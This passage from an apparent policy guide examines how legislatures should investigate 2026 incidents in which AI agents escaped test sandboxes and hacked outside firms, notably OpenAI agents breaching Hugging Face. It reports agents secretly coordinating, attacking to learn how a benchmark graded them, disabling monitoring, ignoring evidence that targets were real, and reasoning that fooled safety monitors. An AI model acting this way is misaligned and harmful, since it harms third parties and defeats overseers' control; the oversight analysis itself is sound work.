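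The return visits improved the evidence a good deal. At first the three researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search left out agents that had only used the message board, so it could make the group look more single-minded than it was. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check this set for gaps, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts of the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, although pieces of many transcripts were missing.

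Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents communicated on the board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model. Most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how ExploitGym would score them. OpenAI and Hugging Face had said that the agents broke in to cheat on the test, and the state attorneys general wrote that the agents wanted to steal an answer key. But the transcripts show that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. They assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have had full marks days earlier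 by handing in what they already had. A rule requiring developers to keep answer keys off the internet would therefore have done little to prevent this attack.

The counts are more reliable than the account of motive. Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reviewing, and one summary did not make clear that an action had been plainly malicious and deceptive. The researchers checked what they could by hand and saw no case of deliberate lying, but were not confident they would have caught it.

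OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. It allowed them to publish only thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than a hundred. They stated that, apart from the cuts they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance covers only their own report. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI's report drew partly on their work, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent accounts would be.

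Members of Congress have described the period under investigation differently. Casar wrote that the researchers could look only at 26 June to 13 July, while Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had allowed them data on a single week. Casar's dates match the formal limits OpenAI set, according to the researchers' own report. But virtually every transcript they read dated from 7 July or later, and only one dated from before the repair of 6 July, so Blumenthal's description is close to what they had to work with. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary posted under the report's title, also gave the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, which may explain some of the confusion.

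### Finding out what staff knew

The seven questions that OpenAI and the researchers agreed on covered the models, their instructions, the agents' conduct and reasoning, and the test itself. They did not cover what OpenAI's staff knew, how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. On these points the public has OpenAI's account, California's allegations, and press reports that rely on unnamed employees. A committee that cites the METR report as an independent check on the company's management overstates the report's scope.

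The obvious person to question is whoever approved the restart on 7 July. Members would want to know what that person had heard about the agents' behaviour since late May, whether anyone advised against restarting, and what would have led them to refuse. An email from 6 July is much better evidence than a recollection from September, because people find it hard to remember what they expected once they know what happened.

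The company's risk classification is useful for the same reason. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's capabilities are and decides which safeguards it needs. Casar and his colleagues asked what rating the models had, who gave it and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test. A release in February gave them grounds to ask. OpenAI, they wrote, had rated the model high risk for cyber security but released it without certain safeguards against misaligned behaviour, because it judged that the model could not act on its own over long periods. The company conceded the same month that it lacked robust tests for that ability.

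Blumenthal also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Another of his questions concerned an abandoned German website where outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that the company knew about the site by June. If so, OpenAI had warning that agents were coordinating in secret before it ran the July tests. Members could establish when the company learned of the site from a single internal message.

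### Separating cause from blame

A cause is something without which the event would have gone differently. Blame also requires that somebody failed in a duty. In the United States, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board looks for the probable cause of a plane crash and leaves liability to the courts. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of the METR report, wanted AI companies to give investigators similar access and editorial independence, and wanted the law to require it if companies did not volunteer.

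Wijk and colleagues identified several contributing causes. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once and let some run for days, which gave them the time and numbers for ambitious joint projects. OpenAI had asked the researchers to consider whether the test contributed. That was a fair question, but the answer can easily be mistaken for an excuse. Impossible tasks help explain why agents tried to cheat, but not why the barrier to the internet failed or why the company restarted the runs.

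They also do not explain why a model given an impossible task attacked another company instead of reporting the problem. METR had argued in July that investigators should ask what drives such behaviour and how training produced it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The work at OpenAI did not cover training, so outsiders have largely not examined the deeper cause.

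Engineers are more likely to talk freely about causes if members have not already announced who is to blame. Casar and his colleagues called for an investigation into "OpenAI's culpability" in the same letter that requested the logs, so a company lawyer would have read every later question as preparation for a charge. A committee could take technical evidence in one session and examine responsibility in another, with different witnesses.

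### What Congress asked for and received

The first request came on 31 July, when Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, jointly wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They set no deadline and attached no questions. A company may say more in a private briefing than it would in writing, but people who were not there cannot check what it said, so staff should follow up with written questions on the main points.

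The 29 signatories of Casar's 10 August letter were all Democrats, the minority party in the House, and could not compel a reply. They asked OpenAI to publish its logs and answer 23 questions, most with several parts, within two weeks. Neither this letter nor the earlier one asked OpenAI to preserve its records.

Some of the 23 questions were very good. The signatories asked what OpenAI still did not know about the incident, which is hard to answer with a prepared statement. They also asked how many times in the past year an internally used model had acted outside its permitted limits, and how many of those cases the company had disclosed. Other questions were less useful, such as the request that OpenAI commit to safeguards that would "guarantee" no repetition, which no engineer could honestly promise.

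On 26 August, two days after the deadline, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the METR researchers published their 91 pages the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said in its report that it had also engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It replied to the members of Congress on 31 August, mostly by pointing to material that was already public. Two days later, Casar answered that this was insufficient and listed nine matters still open. The table compares six of the requests with what OpenAI had supplied. The last two columns rely mainly on Casar's letter, so they reflect the view of someone dissatisfied with OpenAI's response.

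| Asked on 10 August | Supplied by 31 August | Refused or left out |
|---|---|---|
| The logs, in public | Published reports; about 1,300 transcripts shown to the METR researchers | The logs themselves |
| How often models had reached the internet without permission | A footnote that mentioned earlier activity in May and June | Any count or description |
| The models' internal risk classification | Nothing | Level, date, who decided, and whether the required safeguards were in place |
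| Cases in earlier tests where monitoring was disconnected | Nothing | Any confirmation, denial or description |
| The instructions and scoring given to the agents | Descriptions in both reports | The actual text |
| Whether OpenAI had informed law enforcement or any government agency | No agency named | A yes or no |

Most of these are omissions rather than open refusals, so it is unclear whether OpenAI lacked the information or withheld it. Members can avoid this by asking the company to mark each question as answered, withheld (with the reason) or unknown.

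Two senators wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and demanded answers to 16 questions by 1 October, along with records of how OpenAI handles rogue AI activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting such behaviour. He also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", which CyberScoop connected to the company's technical report. Blumenthal sent seven questions, due on 24 September. He first asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment. Casar had requested much the same list a month before.

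The Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a spokesperson responded to senators' questions by saying OpenAI had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Casar had already rejected that answer. As of early December, OpenAI does not seem to have publicly given Casar, Hawley or Blumenthal a fuller reply, though it may have answered in private. Congress does not appear to have issued a subpoena or held a hearing on the break-in. The company had received three sets of overlapping questions, each with its own deadline, which gave it little reason to treat any of them as final. A single letter from Hawley and Blumenthal that began by asking for the number of earlier incidents would have been harder to answer with a link to the report.

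Subpoenas came from other parts of government. Alabama's Attorney General announced one on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general issued another around the start of October, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*.

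### From the incident to a policy question

Chi Onwurah's letter of 4 September to the British AI minister shows how to use an incident without investigating it. She summarised the break-in in one sentence and put four questions to the minister. She asked about reporting requirements, what the incident meant for the UK's safety framework, and how confident the government was that developers tested their models robustly before deployment. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering new legal duties. The House of Commons committee can get answers to these questions without settling the agents' motives, and the minister cannot pass them on to OpenAI.

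Before it recommends anything, a committee should ask what a proposed rule would have changed in July, which the letter does not do. California already had a law on frontier AI, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A duty to report completed attacks would have closed that gap but brought the news forward by a few days at most, because Hugging Face went public three days after it cut the agents off.

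A duty to report internal containment failures might have done more. If OpenAI's security investigation of 5 July had triggered a 24-hour reporting limit, a regulator would have heard by 6 July, the day before the restart. The regulator probably couldn't have done much in a day unless the law also kept the tests paused until the regulator replied. A committee can check every clause it is considering against the timeline in this way, and it will find that some popular proposals would not have changed the incident that inspired them.

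### The California lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The state wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

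The complaint includes a count of incidents that Congress had been unable to get. OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time California sued, IBTimes UK reported. Bonta referred to "80 known incidents" when he announced the case, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The count is OpenAI's own, and nobody has shown that all the incidents were attacks on outsiders. Although the investigators had a subpoena, Bonta said that OpenAI had not given his office the details it wanted in order to assess the incidents, according to the Bulgarian article *Калифорния съди OpenAI*.

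California also described an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent allegedly escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in. If that is accurate, the company had become much faster at detecting an escape since July but was still slow to stop one. A committee could ask OpenAI about this and return to Casar's question about monitoring. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It is not clear whether Casar meant those cases.

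If the case goes forward, both sides will be able to demand documents and question witnesses under oath before any trial, and a judge can enforce those demands. Some of what they find will become public in court filings. This gives legislators a second way to learn the facts, but it is slow, and a settlement could end the case before much comes out. The state makes the allegations in its complaint "based on information and belief", and no court has ruled on them yet.

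The parties also disagree about blame, and legislators will hear their arguments again. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI had described it as a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying it was being singled out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Other developers have reported similar incidents. This helps OpenAI answer the charge that it was unusually careless, but it also supports Bonta's claim, because a danger that the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

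The lawsuit may make OpenAI more guarded with legislators, because the state's lawyers can look for admissions in anything it tells a committee. The company published a good deal before the case began, and it says it will keep sharing information with the attorney general. But the METR researchers felt some pressure to be guarded even without a lawsuit. They wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. A company that faces penalties for each violation has a stronger reason than they did to say little.

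Committees can ask for existing documents instead of new explanations, since lawyers cannot redraft a log or an email from July. They can also ask OpenAI for copies of what it has given California. The company has already collected those documents, so it could not easily object that the work would take too long.

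## Choosing between a broad inquiry and an incident investigation

When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic, Meta and Google had already confirmed that their own models had entered real companies' systems during tests, but members of Congress had concentrated on OpenAI. An incident investigation is better for finding out why one company's safeguards failed, while a broad inquiry is better for finding out how often that happens across the industry. Few committees have the staff to do both thoroughly, so they have to decide which to start with and when to switch.

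### Three developers and one testing company

Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found six in which Claude had attacked outsiders, and grouped these runs into three incidents. In each incident, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside testing company, had supplied the environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were online.

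In four of the six runs, the model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the last, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Irregular called this "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). On 9 September Anthropic announced a fourth incident, from January. On 18 September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular was running (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).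 A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

OpenAI's agents escaped through an unknown software flaw, whereas these models used a connection that was open by mistake. An investigation confined to OpenAI would have pointed towards stronger barriers and missed the supplier that Anthropic, Meta and Google shared. An investigation of Anthropic alone would have found the open connection, but the mistake would have looked like one customer's misunderstanding with a contractor. Comparing the three gives a committee a different option to consider, a standard for how outside testers isolate their environments and who checks that they have.

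### What an incident can settle

An incident leaves records that investigators can compare with a company's earlier statements. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models. It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. By September it had changed its mind, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now described the model's reasoning as biased and its actions as reckless. It regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own account of them.

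The incidents also revealed weaknesses in the company's safeguards. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which review a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led them to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A witness at a general hearing could truthfully have said that Anthropic audits and monitors its models without revealing either weakness.

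But one case studied in depth may be unusual. In a replica of the faulty exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. Members who drafted a law with Mythos 5 in mind would overestimate how often its successors are willing to take such actions, although 30% is still worrying. They would also not know whether another company's monitors fail in the same way.

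Public attention is another reason to investigate an incident, because it helps a committee chair obtain witnesses and time. But it mostly helps people who already control the timetable. In August, Casar and 18 other members of the House of Representatives asked the Speaker for immediate hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath, apparently without success.

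### What a broad inquiry adds

A broad inquiry can establish a base rate (how often something happens in a given number of attempts) and collect negative results. At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Investigators of a break-in would have no reason to ask METR about tests in which nothing went wrong, but a committee considering a standard for testers needs to know who avoided the problem and how.

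Comparison also reveals mistakes. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* suggested that Google's incidents in May might be the earliest of the breakouts, but Anthropic's fourth incident happened four months earlier.

Some risks have not produced an event to investigate. In the letter to the Speaker, Casar and the other members also warned that AI threatens to displace millions of workers. Members could not settle that question from any company's logs and would learn more from employers and labour statistics. If a harm could be catastrophic the first time it occurs, an investigation after the incident would come too late to prevent it.

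Even if a broad inquiry gets past companies' policy statements, the companies may have no figures to give. On 22 July, Anthropic could not have told a committee how many outsiders its models had attacked, because it had not looked. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing either. Anthropic found its fourth incident while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. A committee that wants a base rate should therefore ask developers to search their records, not just report what they already know.

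### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes a similar choice in how Congress oversees agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, making field visits and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up a system that helps citizens and interest groups watch the agency, for example by giving people access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court. According to Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, legislators prefer alarms because interest groups bear the cost of watching, and members can spend their time on problems that constituents care about and will credit them for solving. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress may control its agencies even if it seldom patrols.

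A broad inquiry is like a patrol, while an incident investigation usually starts with an alarm. The comparison is loose because investigators who respond to an alarm must then read documents and question people, much as a patrol would.

The theory works best when the people affected can tell that something has gone wrong. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows about it and can complain to a member of Congress, but a company may not know that an AI agent has entered its systems. In 2026, someone other than the affected company often raised the alarm.

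| Models involved | Who first told the public | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI named its models five days later | 16 July |
| Anthropic's, in Irregular's tests | Anthropic, after searching its records | 30 July and 9 September |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5, in a government test | AISI | 4 August |
| Meta's, in Irregular's test | The Information, a news site | 5 August |
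| Google's, in Irregular's test | The Wall Street Journal | 18 September |

The AISI case was separate from the others. Mythos 5 had internet access by design and used it to take unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) extended the theory to alarms that come from the body under oversight. That body usually has the information legislators want but may be reluctant to give it. Outsiders may talk more readily, but they can mislead legislators for their own ends. Legislators can avoid depending on either by monitoring directly, but that takes a lot of time. Lupia and McCubbins argued that legislators therefore need to know something about an informant's motives. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994), a comment on their article, listed three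 reasons to believe an informant: the person has made a sacrifice, faces a penalty for lying, or is known to want the same things as the legislature.

By the first of these tests, members can believe Anthropic when it says its models broke into other companies, because the admission exposed it to embarrassment and possible lawsuits. Its claim in the same post that its incidents differed from OpenAI's in mostly flattering ways carried no such risk and deserves less weight. The admission may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seems, since a story about a dangerously capable model can impress customers. Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, warned that AI vendors who try to use such incidents for marketing and fundraising are "playing with fire", according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

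Legislatures have less direct power over AI companies than over agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that agencies act on behalf of Congress, which can reject what they propose, but AI companies act for their owners. If someone raises an alarm about a developer, the legislature may have to pass a law before it can do anything. Legislators who oversee AI probably need to look for problems themselves more than the theory recommends, at least until outsiders have enough information to report them.

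### Events that set the agenda

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, unpredictable event that draws attention to a problem. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most of these events changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and interest groups often tried to expand or contain the issue afterwards.

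In 2026, some groups described AI incidents in ways that made them seem smaller, while others used them to argue for slowing AI development. Irregular told reporters that Google's case was not "a materially separate incident", which made the affair seem smaller. Anthropic cited its own incidents as a reason to slow the development of frontier AI. Rozen (2026) reported in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* that Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause work on new models. Even the number of incidents can be disputed in this way. The three developers' own counts add up to eight, whereas Irregular treats the cases as one issue. A committee should record both figures, since eight is the number of times outsiders suffered a break-in and one is the number of faults that had to be fixed.

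Unlike the disasters Birkland studied, AI incidents may not become public until months after they happen. People learn of an earthquake the same day, but Anthropic's January incident and Google's May incidents became public in September, so attention followed the announcement. A company or a newspaper can therefore influence when legislators become interested and whom they focus on.

Birkland (2018) urged caution about the appealing idea that focusing events speed up policies that address the "real" problems. In the Hugging Face case, for example, a rule about hiding answer keys would have been popular but would have done little good. A committee can use the attention an incident attracts to get hearing time and still choose its question on other grounds.

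### How many runs were there?

Suppose a committee thinks containment fails in either 20% or 2% of large test runs, and considers the two rates equally likely. It then hears of one failure. The committee can work out how far to change its mind by using Bayes's rule, which Lupia and McCubbins use in their account of learning. The committee multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

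If the developer made only one run, the chance of a failure was 20% under the first hypothesis and 2% under the second. The starting probabilities are equal and cancel out, so the probability of the first hypothesis becomes:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) = 0.91, or about 91%.

Now suppose the developer made 50 runs and exactly one failed. The chance of that result is about 0.018% if the failure rate is 20% (50 × 0.20 × 0.80⁴⁹) and about 37% if the rate is 2% (50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹). The probability that the failure rate is 20% falls to about 0.05%. With one failure in 12 runs, that probability would be 52%, almost the same as the committee's starting estimate.

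The failure could be identical in all three cases. Investigators could reconstruct every minute of it and still not know whether the failure rate was alarming, so the committee has to ask how many runs there were.

The committee also has to consider how it learned of a failure. Suppose it thinks a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 20% or 2%, and then learns only that at least one of the developer's 200 runs failed. That was almost certain at a 20% rate and about 98% likely at 2%, so the committee should still consider the two rates about equally likely. Committees usually open investigations because something has failed, so they usually start in a similar position.

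Real runs are harder to count than hypothetical ones. Anthropic's first search found six attacks in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts brought the total to seven, or about one in 69 million. The lower rate doesn't mean Claude became 3,000 times safer, because the second search included many transcripts unrelated to cyber security. For a legislature writing a rule about testers, the number of runs in Irregular's environments while the connection was open would be more useful.

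The arithmetic above also assumes that the runs are independent. Four of Anthropic's seven attacks came from the same exercise and hit the same company, so a committee can learn less from them than from four unrelated failures.

A small number of incidents can also make a company's model look safer than it is. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three of its incidents once it identified the targets as real. A model that stops only half the time would still stop in all three incidents one time in eight. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped on its own, but when researchers reran it from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. Members could ask Google whether it has tried the same experiment.

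### Disclosure bias

A developer that monitors its models closely and reports what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. Suppose two developers' agents each escape ten times in the same number of runs, but one developer detects nine escapes and publishes all nine, while the other detects four and publishes one. Anyone who counts public reports will think the first developer is nine times as dangerous.

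Something similar happened in the summer of 2026. Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after finding them. On 10 August, 22 House members sent it a letter demanding an explanation, alongside the one to OpenAI. Google heard from Irregular in late July but kept quiet for seven weeks, until the press found out. It said it had not gone public because its safety measures had worked, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. If legislators question only the companies that come forward, the others have a good reason to delay disclosure.

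OpenAI had made public only about a third of the incidents it reported to California's investigators. It also chose not to disclose its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki until a news agency did, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

A long list of incidents can be serious even if it partly reflects a company's openness. Some of Anthropic's models, for example, kept attacking after they recognised that a target was real. Committees can reduce disclosure bias by asking every developer how it searched for incidents. If a company reports few incidents after a poor search, members should treat its figure as missing data and ask it to search again.

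### Where to start and when to widen

The committee should begin with an incident investigation if the decision it wrote down at the start depends on why a safeguard failed, and if an event, even a near miss, has left records that could explain the failure. Before settling anything else, it should send a request to preserve those records. It should then check whether a court, regulator or outside evaluator is already getting the same answers before it opens the investigation.

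The committee should begin with a broad inquiry if its decision depends on how common a problem is or which companies a rule should cover, or if the harm is gradual or has not happened yet. Whether to make testing compulsory for all frontier developers is such a question, which suggests the Commons business committee was right to choose a broad inquiry in October.

An incident investigation should widen if any of the following happens:

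- a second developer reports a similar event
- the cause lies with a supplier, tool or practice that other developers share
- the company's defence is that the whole industry has the problem
- nobody can say how many runs there were

By 30 July 2026 the first condition was met, and Anthropic's post had named Irregular, a supplier with other customers. A committee could have asked Irregular that week which other developers had used the faulty environment and what their models had reached. Irregular already knew, so members might have learned of Google's incidents in early August. If Irregular had refused to answer in order to protect its clients, the committee could have asked each developer whether Irregular had notified it of a problem. Senator Hawley instead opened an investigation of OpenAI alone on 9 September, nine days before Google confirmed its incidents.

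A committee with enough staff can run both kinds of study at once, with a separate team for each. One team reconstructs the event and deals with the company's lawyers. The other writes to every developer and evaluator and compares the replies. Separate teams are worth the expense because people who have spent a month reading one company's logs will tend to see the same fault everywhere. Both teams should use one set of questions, with the same definitions and dates:

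1. How many test runs of this kind did you carry out this year, and in how many could the model reach the internet?
2. In how many did a model act against a system outside the test?
3. How did you search for such cases, and which records did the search leave out?
4. Who built the test environment, and who checked that it was isolated?
5. Who noticed each case first, and when did you tell the people affected?
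6. Which cases did you decide not to publish, and why?

The company under investigation answers the same questions as every other developer, while the investigating team works out the answers from the company's records. If the two sets of answers agree, members have some reason to trust the replies from developers they have not investigated. If they differ, members know which answers to check elsewhere. A committee with only one or two researchers can send the questions first, since letters take little staff time, and then investigate the company whose reply is hardest to believe.

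### Signs of a wrong choice

An incident investigation was probably the wrong choice if the other developers' cases turn out to have a different cause and the committee's proposed rule would have prevented none of them. A law requiring stronger barriers, based on OpenAI's case, would have done little about a connection that was open by mistake. The committee may still have learned something true about OpenAI, but it should broaden its inquiry before recommending a rule for all developers.

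A broad inquiry has gone wrong if, after two months, it has collected every company's safety policy but no figures from any of them, or if a company has deleted the records of an important event in that time. It would be more embarrassing if logs from a later incident showed that a safeguard had already been failing for months when the committee took the company's word that it worked. Examining a single case might have exposed the failure.

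If the committee said only that such failures were rare, a new incident is weaker evidence that the committee was wrong. At a failure rate of 2% per run, a developer that makes 50 runs has a 64% chance of at least one failure.

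## Getting evidence from AI developers

Most of the evidence a committee needs is in developers' files, whichever kind of inquiry it chooses. Legislators can ask for those files or order a company to produce them. They can also pass a law requiring every developer to report routinely, but this takes longer.

### What developers hold

Developers release most new models with a system card, a document that reports the company's own tests and safeguards. They keep most of their other records private.

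| Record | What it can prove | How a company can present it selectively |
|---|---|---|
| System card | What the company told the public when it released a model | It chooses which tests to include, and may have run them on an earlier version |
| Unpublished evaluations | What the company knew, and when | It hands over a summary, or only the tests the model passed |
| Test and agent logs | What an agent did, step by step | It chooses the search that decides which logs outsiders see |
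| Internal risk classification | Whether the company applied the safeguards its own rules required | It gives the final rating and leaves out earlier drafts and objections |
| Incident records | How often safeguards failed and how fast staff reacted | It defines "incident" narrowly |
| Training compute | How large a training run was | It counts the main run and leaves out later training |
| Plans for unreleased models | Whether a new rule would arrive before the next model | It gives the public release date but not the date staff start using the model |

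These records are most useful when read in pairs. A system card alone provides little evidence about safety, because the company wrote it to accompany a product. But if the company reports no worrying behaviour in the card and found some in an internal test the week before, members can ask who knew about the test and why the company left it out. A committee also needs evaluations alongside training compute figures, because compute shows how big a model is but not what it can do.

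A company can also answer a question about results with a figure about effort. In October 2026 OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on having its models search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power now went into improving alignment, or getting models to do what people intend. Neither figure measures whether fewer agents are escaping. Members should ask how OpenAI defines alignment work, since the percentage depends on that definition, and what the percentage was a year earlier.

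### From a letter to a legal duty

A letter from a single member is the weakest way to obtain any of this. It takes almost no effort and can go out the same day, but the company may ignore it or, as OpenAI did with Congress in August, reply mostly with links. A letter from a committee chair itself has no more legal force, but companies take it more seriously because the chair can follow it with a hearing and, in some legislatures, a subpoena (a legal order to testify or produce documents).

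Invited testimony lets members press a witness who gives a vague answer, but the company usually decides whom to send, and the testimony can still produce very little evidence. An Australian Senate committee that spent eight months on AI in 2024 complained in its report of "the disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions" by large developers, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*.

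An oath adds less of a penalty for lying than people tend to assume, because in the United States a knowingly false statement to a congressional investigation is a crime even if the witness is not under oath. A company can also send a witness who truthfully doesn't know the answer, in which case an oath doesn't help.

A closed session has no extra legal force, but it removes the excuse that an answer would help attackers or competitors. However, members can't quote what they hear. The committee should agree beforehand on what it may publish from the session, such as totals and dates, and hear all other evidence in public.

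A summons or subpoena works best for obtaining documents. Staff need to know what to ask for before drafting one, so it helps to send written questions first. A statutory duty to disclose is the strongest instrument because it covers developers that have attracted no attention and still applies after a committee has turned to other work.

### What five legislatures can compel

The US Congress is in the strongest position to get evidence from developers, partly because most leading ones are American. Its committees can subpoena witnesses and documents, but individual members and the minority party cannot. Many House chairs can issue a subpoena alone, whereas Senate committees often need a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. Defying a subpoena is a crime punishable by up to 12 months in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so a company on good terms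 with the administration runs less risk. A chamber can also go to court to enforce a subpoena, though this may take longer than the two years a Congress lasts. In practice, Congress cannot compel evidence from foreign citizens who stay abroad, including the staff of Chinese developers.

The House of Commons gives its select committees the power to send for "persons, papers and records". If somebody refuses a summons, the committee can report them to the House, which can declare a contempt. Further punishment is unlikely, because the House last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880. A committee cannot summon people who are abroad. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, refused to appear before the Commons culture committee and stayed in the United States. That November, the committee learned that Ted Kramer, an American app developer who was suing Facebook, was in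 London with some of the company's internal papers. The House sent an official to his hotel, and Kramer handed the papers over. The committee published them, although a California court had sealed them. A British committee should therefore find out who is in the country and what they have with them. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its leaders are easier to summon than those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

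In Australia, the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 lets either house punish contempt by imprisoning a person for up to six months or fining a company up to A$25,000. OpenAI was spending about that much every 50 minutes on its search for incidents. Australian committees can order a local employee to attend, but that person may not have access to logs in San Francisco.

Canadian committees can also summon anyone in the country, and the House of Commons can punish a refusal. In April 2024, the House called a government contractor, Kristian Firth, to the bar of the chamber for a public reprimand because he had not answered a committee's questions. In 2019, the House ethics committee summoned Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, but they did not come. The committee could only approve another summons for the next time they visited Canada.

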